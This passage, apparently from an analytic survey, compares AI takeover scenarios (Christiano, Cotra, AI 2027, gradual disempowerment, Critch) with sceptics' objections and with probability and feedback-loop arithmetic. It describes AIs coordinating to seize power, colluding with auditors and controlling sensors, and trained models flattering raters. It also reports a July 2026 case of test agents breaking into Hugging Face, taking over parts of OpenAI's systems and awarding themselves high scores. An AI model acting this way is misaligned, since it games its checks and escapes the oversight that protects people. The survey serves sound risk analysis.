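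Christiano imagines the danger arising when conditions change, as in a war, a serious cyberattack or a natural disaster. A few automated systems go wrong, which worsens the crisis and puts more systems in situations unlike their training, and those systems fail too. Afterwards, people are left with powerful, influence-seeking systems that nobody can remove. None of these systems has to be a superintelligence. They may not even need to communicate, because each can detect the crisis and infer that the others are likely to act during it.

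Many safety plans use some AI systems to police the rest. In Patel's interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Carl Shulman, a longtime AI risk researcher, explains why this might fail. If every system would prefer a takeover, and they can coordinate to act at once, none has a reason to stop the others. The takeover methods he discusses include cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, robot armies, the threat of biological weapons, and offers of technology to countries that cooperate. Human governments already use, or could use, most of these methods, and none requires molecular nanotechnology.

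In 2022 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, explained in detail why many AI systems might pursue the same goal. She imagined a company called Magma that trains one model, Alex, to do scientific work on a computer and rewards it according to human ratings. The raters make mistakes and have prejudices, so a model that understands them well can score higher by telling them what they want to hear than by being honest, and training will favour the model that does so. Magma then runs a great many copies of Alex, which do research faster than people can follow. At some point the copies could achieve more of their goals by seizing control than by continuing to please their raters. Cotra assumed that companies were racing and that they took no specific measures to prevent such a takeover.

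Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the same foundation, argued in an essay that year that these copies would be dangerous even if none was cleverer than a capable person. Using Cotra's estimates, he calculated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. A hidden population of that size, working without sleep and able to earn money and hire people, would threaten any government. The number is rough because it depends on how much computing power training takes compared with running the finished model, but his main point holds even if the number is a hundred times too high.

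The best-known scenario of this kind is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses its AIs to speed up its own research, and during 2027 the AIs progress from excellent programmers to superintelligence. The company's researchers find evidence that the newest model, Agent-4, is working against them, and the story leaks to the press. A committee of company and government officials then has to decide whether to keep using the model.

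*AI 2027* has two endings. In one, the committee carries on because a Chinese rival is only months behind. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4 and wins over the company and the government by being extremely useful. The American and Chinese AIs then negotiate a peace treaty and build a system that is supposed to enforce it but actually serves the two AIs. Robot factories spread with official approval. In 2030 the AIs no longer need people and kill them with biological weapons. In the other ending, the committee slows down and the engineers return to models whose reasoning they can read.

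The final attack in *AI 2027* is as quick as any in Yudkowsky's stories, and in both, the AIs that cause extinction no longer depend on human industry. But in *AI 2027* the public knows about the problem three years before the end, and governments give the AIs most of their power. Growth can therefore be continuous even if the final attack is sudden.

All these accounts are weakest in explaining why the AIs would cooperate. Copies of one model might share a goal, but then they would act much like a single system, and the account would again have to explain how that system outgrew its rivals. Systems from different companies may have different goals, and each could gain by exposing the others to humans for a reward. Christiano's crisis partly avoids this problem because the systems only have to fail at the same time, which takes no agreement. But it does not explain why they would then divide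 the world peacefully among themselves, or why humans could not play them off against each other.

### Christiano's warnings in 2026

For years, people in the field regarded Christiano as the hopeful alternative to Yudkowsky. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, he still gave a 15% chance of the most advanced AI by 2030 and 40% by 2040, which Patel called relatively modest timelines. He has since become much more worried. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported on 9 September that he was joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees the company. He wrote in his *personal statement on joining the openai nonprofit board* (2026) that the industry was not on track to reduce the risk of catastrophic loss of control to an acceptable level. Two months later, he repeated the warning in stronger terms in the Hinton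 Lectures in Toronto.

Christiano attached different conditions to his estimates, and the press did not always report them. El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) reported that he compared the chance of a takeover in the coming years to a coin flip, but the transcript in Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) shows that he meant the chance if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He said he hoped the real chance was much lower, because he did not expect them to do that. The figures from the podcast he recorded that month come from quotations in Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

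| Occasion | Event | Chance | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| September statement | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control within one year | 4% | None; all things considered |
| September statement | The same within three years | 15% | None; all things considered |
| November lecture | AI takeover, with no date attached | "Something like a coin flip" | Developers take the fastest and easiest route |
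| November podcast | Loss of control within one year | Nearer 10% than 1% | None stated |
| November podcast | The same | Significantly more than 10% | Developers go at full speed, without precautions that would slow them much |
| November podcast | Superintelligence within one year | About one third | Development does not slow down |

In the lecture, Christiano also said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", and that even with realistic policy responses the risk remained "exceptionally high". He gave no number for either claim. He saw some risk even in the next six to twelve months, but placed much of it later. By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would run the world as humans do now, and that a person trying to stop them would do about as well as one trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die,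 but his figures are not estimates of extinction. He presented all his figures as personal judgements, without a model behind them.

It is hard to tell whether he became more pessimistic between September and November. A 4% risk is nearer to 1% than to 10% by subtraction, but slightly nearer to 10% by ratio, which is how people often think about small risks. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he did raise his estimate of the chance that progress would keep accelerating, from 50% to about two thirds in two months, based on data he trusted only a little. Three researchers from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, spent weeks examining data inside Anthropic and reached a similar conclusion, but could not publish the results.

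In September, Christiano gave two reasons for concern. The first is that companies may completely automate AI research within several months to several years. If the resulting feedback loop is strong enough, the next six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the field has made since the Transformer, the 2017 design that underlies today's language models. The second is that companies train AI agents to get as much reward as possible, which can teach them to cheat and hide it.

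Christiano's example was an incident from July 2026. As El Diario de Sonora summarises his account, AI agents that OpenAI was testing found that cheating was the quickest way to finish their tasks, but that they would lose points if the graders caught them. They got out onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and code, to learn more about how OpenAI was grading them. In less than a week they controlled parts of OpenAI's internal systems and had started giving themselves high scores. Christiano asked what would happen if the AI systems of 2028 failed in the same way. He described how AIs could take control of one company, spread across the internet, absorb other companies and recruit human allies until people could no longer stop them.

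Mowshowitz suspects that many people will not believe this last part, and lists several ways the process could stop. For instance, the agents might get their high scores and want nothing more, or someone might notice before the damage became permanent. Christiano answers that if people can always discover the cheating and correct the grades, an agent that cares enough about its score has a reason to stop them, and stopping them permanently takes a great deal of power. The July agents did not reason that far. Wiblin acknowledges in his introduction to the lectures that they did not see humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely.

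Christiano now takes seriously something close to the intelligence explosion he thought unlikely in 2018. His account still differs from the sudden-takeover story in ways other than speed. He describes a swarm of agents, widespread use of AI and visible accidents beforehand, and he believes slowing down would substantially reduce the danger.

### Losing control without an attack

The first part of *What Failure Looks Like* describes a world in which nobody attacks anyone. Some goals are easier to measure than others. A police force can count reported crimes more easily than it can tell whether people are safe, and a survey can record how satisfied people say they are but not whether their lives are going well. AI will make it much easier to achieve whatever people can measure. An AI told to reduce reported crime might prevent crime, but it might also discourage people from reporting it.

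Today people can notice such failures and change the target. Christiano worries that this will get harder as AI systems become better at producing good numbers and the world becomes too complicated for people to judge by other means. In his scenario, companies report record profits and citizens report that they are content, while human wishes have less and less effect on what happens. No one loses a battle, and people might even survive, but the outcome is bad because they no longer decide anything important.

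Christiano's later *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) describes how this could turn violent. An automated factory colludes with the automated auditors and reports excellent results for a quarter in which it earned nothing. People discover the fraud and add better sensors and stricter penalties, which work for a while. Eventually it becomes easier for the AI systems to control the sensors than to make the world good, so they seize the cameras and records and kill or disempower anyone who might interfere.

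Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, emphasized competition. In his "Production Web" (2021), companies replace their managers with AI because it is cheaper and faster, and then replace their executives. Automated companies trade mainly with each other, at a pace people cannot follow. A board that slowed down would lose business to competitors, and the profits and cheap goods keep shareholders and regulators happy. The companies' output grows until it uses up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines can do without.

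Critch argues that removing any one of these companies would change nothing, because another would take its place. If he is right, a safety researcher who examined every AI separately might find none plotting against humanity. This seriously challenges the idea, shared by Yudkowsky and his usual critics, that the main task is to get the goals of individual systems right.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, explains why the problem might affect governments and culture as well as companies. Institutions treat people tolerably well partly because they need them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, companies need workers, and ideas spread only if people find them worth repeating. Once AI can do all this work, institutions can serve people badly and still prosper. Each loss of influence makes the others more likely, since people who lose economic power find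 it harder to defend their political power. Co-author David Krueger said in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that as AI automates the economy, "we are handing over more and more power to it".

Even people who fear that AIs will seize power expect much of this handover to happen. In his interview with Patel, Christiano said his typical future included continuing economic and military competition between groups of humans, with AI systems doing more and more of the money-making and fighting for them. He was describing something like the best outcome people could achieve. The same transfer of work might leave people comfortably retired or disempowered, depending on whether the AIs continue to act on their behalf.

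The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative existential risk. A decisive risk is an abrupt catastrophe, such as a sudden AI takeover. In an accumulative one, smaller harms build up and weaken society until it can no longer recover from a shock. She calls her example the "Perfect Storm MISTER", after its components: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance with the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Manipulated voters, for instance, choose worse governments, which are less able to deal with a cyberattack or a financial crisis. Her scenario ends in the collapse of society, whereas Kulveit and his co-authors describe institutions that keep working efficiently without benefiting anyone.

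The gradual accounts make a stronger case for permanent loss of control than for extinction. They need few assumptions about what AI systems want, because ordinary motives, such as keeping costs down and staying ahead of a rival, explain most of what happens. They have more trouble explaining why everyone would die. Critch gives a physical cause, the loss of water and air, but this would take some time, and even the companies' owners would notice it. The owners would then have a reason to stop the AIs, and they could do so unless the AIs were willing and able to resist.

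### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that the gradual scenarios portray people as far too passive. He looks mainly at the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and his co-authors, in which feedback between the economy, politics and culture only makes things worse. In real societies, harm also provokes resistance, which can slow or reverse a trend.

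Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, who smashed textile machinery in England in 1811 and 1812, and the farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. The people who now stand to lose their jobs are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than nineteenth-century weavers. Jedlička also expects the millions whose income depends on AI to defend it, which could lead to open political conflict between the two camps.

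Jedlička argues that the most serious disruptions may come from the expectation of advanced AI as well as from the technology itself. Fear of powerful AI could cause strikes, bans or unrest while the AI is still fairly weak, just as a bank with sound accounts can fail if customers expect it to and withdraw their money. He calls such a break a "social singularity".

The gradual scenarios also treat the world as more uniform than it is. The European Union has stronger labour protection than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party has much tighter control over companies and public debate. Jedlička therefore expects AI to spread at different speeds and with different results, whereas Kulveit and his co-authors foresee "global and permanent" disempowerment. He considers *AI 2027* more realistic in this respect because it includes the rivalry between the United States and China.

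This is a fair criticism of any prediction that control will slip away smoothly, but it is less effective against the claim that control will slip away at all. The Luddites and the farm workers did not stop mechanisation, and Jedlička acknowledges that their direct impact was often short-lived. The writers won limits on the use of AI because studios still needed them. If AI removes that need, as *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts, a strike loses most of its force. Jedlička notes that Kulveit and his co-authors briefly consider a revolt and expect AI-equipped security forces to contain it. His argument therefore applies best to the early years, when people still have something to withhold, and it makes those years more important than the gradual scenarios suggest.

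Differences between countries could also help or hinder efforts to keep control of AI. A country with strict rules might show others how to keep control, or it might fall behind and abandon the rules. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano spoke in his second lecture about the risks of not using AI while other people, companies and countries do. Jedlička's objection does not apply to a sudden takeover, because nobody would have time to organise a strike.

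### Seven scenarios compared

In 2021 the researchers Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin sorted seven of these scenarios by whether AI capabilities jump within a very short time, whether one system or several take over, and what kind of misalignment is to blame. In outer misalignment, developers train an AI towards the wrong target and it learns that target, such as reducing reported crime rather than crime itself. In inner misalignment, the AI learns some other goal that happened to produce good scores during training, such as avoiding being switched off.

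| Scenario | Sudden jump? | Systems in control | Misalignment | How people lose control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box (Bostrom, Yudkowsky) | Yes | One | Outer or inner | One superintelligence overpowers everybody |
| Flash Economy (Critch) | Yes, over months | Several | Outer | Automated industries become too strong to stop and use up what people need |
| *What Failure Looks Like*, part 1 (Christiano) | No | Many | Outer | AIs pursue measurable targets, and human wishes gradually stop mattering |
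| *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano) | No | Many | Outer | AIs seize the sensors and records by which people judge them |
| Production Web (Critch) | No | Many | Outer | Automated companies outgrow human control and use up what people need |
| *What Failure Looks Like*, part 2 (Christiano) | No | Many | Inner | AIs that want influence break away during a crisis |
| Soft takeoff with a decisive lead (Kokotajlo) | No | One | Outer or inner | One AI pulls ahead of the others and defeats them |

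The sudden-takeover scenario is the only one of these accounts that combines a sudden jump in AI capability with a single winner. The Flash Economy has the jump but several winners. Several AI systems become superintelligent within months of a breakthrough, fast enough to surprise everyone but slowly enough for the breakthrough to spread. To avoid fighting, the systems divide the Earth and the space above it into cone-shaped sectors. In the first year, people enjoy free housing and plenty of goods. By the second, they depend completely on the machines, and the factories are too well defended for anyone to shut down.

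In Kokotajlo's scenario, by contrast, many AIs are already at work and have reason to obey the rules. Then one buys more computers, uses them to improve itself and becomes unbeatable without a sudden jump in capability. This requires a modest lead to grow into a decisive one, and whether it would is separately disputed.

In a second article that year, Clarke and Martin examine what each type of story has to assume. In the sudden version, the AI must be extraordinarily capable, because it starts with no army, factory or legal standing, and people may oppose it as soon as they understand what it is. But this version requires very few human mistakes. A company builds the system and perhaps releases it, and no decision after that matters. There is no need to explain why people keep using a dangerous technology, because they never get the chance to stop.

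In the slow versions, AI systems get their power from people. A system that already runs ports, power stations and drones needs much less skill to defeat its owners than one that has to break out of a laboratory. In the first part of *What Failure Looks Like*, it needs no ability to take over. But these stories last for years, and in most of them things visibly go wrong, so they have to explain why companies and governments continue to deploy such systems after repeated accidents. The usual explanation is that competition is so intense that nobody dares to stop, and that the responses to the accidents seem adequate but are not.

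That response depends on how well small repairs work. If developers can correct every fault as it appears, there is no catastrophe. If repairs never work, accidents multiply, and people will probably become frightened enough to stop. The slow stories are most plausible between these extremes, where repairs work well enough to keep everyone confident until the systems are too powerful to correct. The sudden-takeover story doesn't depend on how well repairs work, because there is no time for them.

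Clarke and Martin compare two precedents to judge how likely people are to press on through a series of warnings. After 1945, governments with nuclear weapons did not use them in every war where doing so might have brought an advantage, because the danger was obvious and immediate. Industry carried on with fossil fuels for decades after the first good evidence of climate change, because the profits were immediate, while the damage came later and fell largely on others. AI will resemble fossil fuels more if its benefits arrive years before its harms and its developers do not bear the cost. The Hugging Face incident fits neither precedent neatly. The harm came quickly and struck OpenAI's own systems, but it was small, and the incentive to build better AI remained.

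Because of this trade-off, evidence against one scenario may not count against another. Strict regulation after an accident would be strong evidence against the slow scenarios, which require the response to fail, but weak evidence against Yudkowsky's, in which the AI causes no accidents before it is sure of winning. Evidence that capabilities grow steadily would count heavily against Yudkowsky's scenario but barely affect Critch's and Christiano's. Rejecting the "brain in a box" scenario is therefore not, by itself, a reason to think AI takeover is unlikely.

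Clarke and Martin also used their scheme to create new scenarios. In one, an AI only slightly better than its rivals has one decisive advantage, such as a new weapon or an unusually effective way to manipulate people. In another, badly behaved AIs cause a series of disasters so damaging that a fairly weak system can take over what remains.

The two best-known stories of 2025 also fall between the original categories. *AI 2027* has an intelligence explosion over months, but also official deployment and a bargain between rival AIs. Sable hides like the brain in a box, but it needs a lot of human help before it can improve itself. Because the Sable story requires a smaller technical leap than the brain in a box does, it has to assume that people make many more mistakes.

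## The case that a sudden AI takeover will not happen

Sceptics of the sudden-takeover scenario all think it requires too many things to happen in the AI's favour. Most do not claim that AI will stop improving. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think its capabilities will probably go on increasing indefinitely. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that people can still keep control, because an AI's ability to solve problems does not by itself give it power over the world. Other sceptics doubt that AI can improve itself explosively, or that it will take the form of one agent with plans of its own.

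### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's environment. People today have far more of it than Stone Age people did, although their brains are nearly the same. MIRI and Byrnes see human dominance as showing what a better brain can do, but Narayanan and Kapoor credit it to knowledge and tools, and they consider AI one more tool. They therefore compare an AI with people who use AI, and see no useful sense in which the AI alone would be more intelligent.

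Even a grandmaster can hardly improve on a chess program's moves, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that few real tasks reward very fast calculation as chess does. Where speed does matter, as in a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part and people stay in charge of the whole system. They therefore predict that AI will not clearly outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

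Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, think most of the error left in human forecasts comes from chance, which no amount of intelligence can remove. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, had objected that human forecasters are unlikely to be near the limit, because humans evolved on the African savannah, where nothing selected for the best possible forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they had never thought biology set the limit, and that training, data and computers have improved human forecasting and better AI will improve it further.

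Recent evidence counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI was more persuasive than debating champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that their prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interests, and that people often give to charity willingly. But takeover stories seldom need anyone to act against their own interests knowingly, and AI no longer seems limited to human skill at the kind of persuasion they do need. The laboratory helper in Yudkowsky's story, for example, thinks the work is an ordinary paid job.

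Narayanan and Kapoor mainly propose stopping capable AI from gaining power, rather than ensuring that a powerful AI has good goals (alignment). In their guide, they write that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Engineers can limit an AI's power with methods they already know, such as giving a program only the access its task requires, making its actions reversible, monitoring it, and installing automatic cut-offs. Other AI systems can also help. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, expects personal AI assistants to block manipulation much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) takes this argument from his appearance on Lex Fridman's podcast.

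Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies to try systems out on minor tasks before trusting them with important ones. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it steals them. Its makers would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone let it run a factory. This is a good answer to stories about an AI that takes its orders too literally, but a weaker one to the treacherous turn, because an AI that was biding its time would pass the early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, because developers can examine a system's internals and better AI should help them detect deception.

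The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is some evidence against this view. The agents were still in testing and took access that nobody had given them, so a policy of granting access slowly would not have stopped them, although people did find out what the agents had done.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could show this. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. It was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements showed which. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, objects to labeling a risk speculative and then giving it low priority. If anything, the asteroid example supports this objection, because astronomers responded to the 2%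 estimate by studying the asteroid more closely.

The argument has two further gaps. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out military AI, where governments may be least willing to accept safeguards that slow them down. They also believe obstacles in the outside world would keep a self-improving AI from becoming a superintelligence, but they concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens.

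### Doubts about the explosion and the agent

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, disputes the idea of an intelligence explosion in "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2024). The hypothesis requires AI's intelligence to grow at an accelerating rate through many rounds of improvement, until it far exceeds that of people. Thorstad expects the growth to slow, because good ideas get harder to find, the slowest part of a process holds back the rest, and physical resources run short. He adds that ability often rises much more slowly than the resources used to improve it. Chess programs, for instance, have needed exponentially more computing power for steady gains in strength.

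The philosopher David Chalmers argued that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, so that each round of improvement makes the next one possible. Thorstad objects that the case for an intelligence explosion depends almost entirely on this premise, and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom gives strong evidence for it. This is a good reason not to be confident in an explosion, but it does not show that returns will fall fast enough to prevent one. It also hardly affects Byrnes's argument, in which a new kind of AI becomes dangerous without improving itself.

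In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis finds "exactly zero instances" of an intelligence explosion in the sixty years since I. J. Good described one. He says that performance has risen smoothly with computing power, that attempts at self-improvement have stalled after a round or two, and that people invented every major new design from 2023 to 2025. He also sees diminishing returns. Yearly research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the annual gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6.

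The MMLU figures are weaker evidence than he thinks. Nobody can score above 100%, and the leading models were already near the top, so their gains had to shrink however fast they were improving. It is also too early to say that Good's prediction of an intelligence explosion has failed, because his argument starts from a machine that can design better machines than people can, and by 2025 nobody had built one.

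Part of this argument is out of date, because AI progress is no longer produced only by people. El Louadi held that people control every stage of AI development, and Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that the field was nowhere near recursive self-improvement. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. People still supervised the work, so this is not Good's runaway process.

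Eric Drexler, whose work on molecular machines was the source of the weapon in several versions of the scenario, doubts that advanced AI has to be an agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he proposed that AI could arrive as many separate services, each with a bounded task such as translating documents or designing chips. A service receives a job with limited time and computing power, delivers the result and stops. It could be far better than any human at designing chips without having any goal that depends on what happens after it finishes.

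In Drexler's model, AI research is a collection of services. Some propose designs, others train and test them, and people decide what to build. Each advance could speed up the next, and progress could become very fast, without any single system improving itself. For large projects, several services could suggest plans, others could criticise them, and people could choose, so no superintelligent planner with its own goals would be needed. If someone later built a superintelligent agent, the world would already have superhuman services for defence.

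Drexler accepted that people could build agents and argued only that they did not need to. Companies built them anyway, because a customer who hands over a week's work does not want to approve every step. The systems that broke into Hugging Face were agents of this sort. His model is therefore more useful today as advice about what to build than as a forecast. However, AI has spread through many products and companies before any system has become superintelligent, as his model describes.

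### Luuk's six conditions

These objections concern different parts of the story. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, puts the parts in order. Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer, distinguishes an AI's intelligence, knowledge and control. Intelligence is its skill at choosing which ideas are worth testing, knowledge is what it knows or can look up, and control is the set of actions it can carry out. A "fast" change takes from minutes to a couple of weeks, and a "slow" one takes months or years. His chain has six conditions:

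- T1: Someone creates a superintelligent agent. Drexler and Thorstad give reasons to doubt this.
- T2: The agent either has enough knowledge to cause a catastrophe from the start (T2a) or lacks some of it (T2b).
- T3: If it lacks some, it gets the rest quickly (T3a) or slowly (T3b). Luuk expects this to be slow wherever it takes physical experiments, and supports the claim with a simulation.
- T4: It turns its knowledge into control of something that could cause a catastrophe, quickly (T4a) or slowly (T4b). Safeguards like those of Narayanan and Kapoor are meant to prevent this.
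- T5: With enough knowledge and control, it is competent to cause the catastrophe.
- T6: It misuses that competence quickly (T6a), eventually (T6b) or never (T6c). Whether it does is the alignment problem.

A fast catastrophe follows if

*T1 and (T2a or T3a) and T4a and T5 and T6a*

are all true. Luuk describes three ways this could happen. Something capable of causing a catastrophe may already exist behind a few passwords or signatures, so that the agent only has to get past them. The attack may take place entirely on computers, where trial and error is quick. Or the agent may have to invent a physical technology, such as Yudkowsky's molecular machines, and in that case Luuk thinks the fast route fails. He takes purely digital attacks much more seriously, and recommends putting a physical key or a second person's approval in front of critical actions.

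The chain does not establish extinction, since an AI could have what Luuk calls "catastrophic supremacy" and leave people alive. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that an argument for extinction must also explain why people scattered across the planet, in very different circumstances, would all die. The chain also does not cover the newest version of the scenario. Sable needs three years and a pandemic to gain control, so Yudkowsky and Soares do not assume T4a. A proof that fast takeover is impossible would therefore not refute them.

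### Multiplying the steps

If six independent steps each have an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all six happen is about 26%. At 50% each, it is about 1.6%. Someone could therefore think each step is as likely as not and still conclude that the scenario will almost certainly not happen.

Luuk assigns no probabilities, and the six steps in his chain are not independent. T5 follows from his definitions once the agent has enough knowledge and control. T2 and T3 are two ways to have the knowledge in time, and the agent needs only one of them. If each step other than T5 has an 80% chance, the chance that the agent has the knowledge from the start or gets it quickly is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 96%. The chance of the whole chain is then 0.8 × 0.96 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 49%.

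| Chance of each uncertain step | Six separate steps | The chain as Luuk wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26% | 49% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 9.4% |

Both columns are still calculated as if the steps were independent, but a superintelligence that could learn everything it needed in a week would probably also be good at gaining control. Suppose we are equally likely to live in either of two worlds. In one, intelligence overcomes most obstacles, and each of six steps has a 90% chance of happening. In the other, it overcomes few, and each step has a 10% chance. The average chance for each step is 50%, as in the table, but the chance that all six happen is about 27%, seventeen times the result of multiplying six 50% chances together.

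Luuk discusses an extreme form of this reply, which holds that every complex system has a flaw that gives access to critical controls and that a superintelligence will find it. If that were true, T4 would add almost nothing to T1. He answers that the AI would have to find the flaw, get enough access to exploit it and act before anyone responded, and that its chances depend on how people have built each system. Safeguards can also fail together simply because they share technology. Sienicki and Sienicki note that if essential institutions rely on the same models and infrastructure, one fault could affect many of them at once.

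However closely the steps are linked, the chance that all of them happen cannot be higher than the chance of the least likely one. If even a superintelligence had only a 2% chance of developing molecular weapons within weeks, a scenario that required those weapons would have at most a 2% chance of happening.

If one weapon failed, an AI could try another. In "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk" (2018), the researcher Kaj Sotala argued that a catastrophe does not depend on any single sequence of events. An AI might escape from its developers, or they might release it to make money. It might gain power by improving rapidly, or because people gradually hand over control. Sotala also thought an AI could do enormous damage without a decisive strategic advantage, as long as it was strong enough to threaten human society.

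The risk analysts Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum had already drawn such routes as a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to trace how a complex system could fail. An event becomes less likely with each additional cause it requires, but more likely with each additional cause that could produce it alone. If an AI had five independent ways to take control, each with a 10% chance of working, there would be about a 41% chance that at least one would work.

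Several of the alternative routes Sotala describes are slow or involve many AI systems, so they make some kind of AI catastrophe more likely without making a sudden takeover by one system more likely.

Yudkowsky calls the misuse of this arithmetic the "multiple-stage fallacy". Almost any event looks improbable if you divide it into enough stages. His example was the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at 2%. Trump won, which doesn't prove the estimate wrong, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. But the method was poor, because a candidate who has got through four stages is probably stronger than people thought, so his chance at the fifth should go up. Yudkowsky adds that people are reluctant to give any stage a chance close to 100%, and that they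 forget about other routes to the same result.

Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps can still be useful if each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have happened. In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used this method, with six steps, to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. He got about 5%, and later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Because he gave a probability for each step, readers can at least see which one they dispute.

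Counting steps is therefore a poor way to defend scepticism. Sceptics have a better argument when they identify one step that the AI cannot avoid and that greater intelligence would do little to speed up. Luuk points to physical experiments, while Narayanan and Kapoor point to gaining access, which people can withhold. To justify near-certainty, believers would have to explain how an AI could complete or bypass that step, not just say that a superintelligence would think of something. Sceptics who call the danger negligible have to show that the barrier will still be in place when it is needed. Luuk himself warns that companies have commercial reasons to give AI broad access and to remove approvals that slow it down.

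Koçak and colleagues used language models to compare 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk from Fridman's podcast. They judged that 82% of the pairs reached incompatible conclusions, but the speakers rarely disagreed about present facts. For example, LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence, agreed on the current state of the technology and that human extinction would be unacceptable. They disagreed about how fast AI would become more capable and whether people could recover from its failures.

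## Would AI capability jump in days or weeks?

The strict version of the sudden-takeover scenario requires an AI to go from roughly human ability to superintelligence within days or weeks. A takeoff that lasted a year would disrupt most people's plans, but it would still leave time for rivals to catch up and for people to notice. For a leap within weeks, either AI systems would have to improve AI extremely quickly, or someone would have to find a method that suddenly makes existing computers far more capable. Economists have modelled the feedback loop of AI improving AI in some detail, and their models can now be compared with several years of measurements.

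### How quickly a feedback loop could run

Bostrom's ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance (how hard a system is to improve) is compatible with almost any speed of improvement. If an AI does all the work of improving itself and its recalcitrance stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially, and each doubling takes the same time. The doublings get shorter only if recalcitrance falls as the system improves, and nobody can measure recalcitrance directly.

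Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson replaced it with something closer to measurable in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They use r for the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research ever done on it doubles. Software that is twice as efficient does the same work with half the computing power. If AI supplies all the research, each doubling of software therefore lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last one, and twice as many researchers are doing it. Its length, compared with the last, is

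*2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)*

If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last and the loop keeps accelerating on its own, while if r is below 1, each doubling takes longer. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes four months.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Length of the tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | About 18 years | Nearly 5 years |
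| 1 | The same | 40 months | 4 months |
| 1.5 | 21% shorter | About 17 months | About 15 days |
| 3 | 37% shorter | About 11 months | About 2 days |
| No upper limit | 50% shorter | About 8 months | About 6 hours |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. One way to gauge that gain is the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that the research organisation Epoch AI builds from the results of many tests. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use a relation between efficiency and the index that works out at about 4.5 points per doubling. A thousandfold gain would then add about 45 points, slightly more than the 41 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

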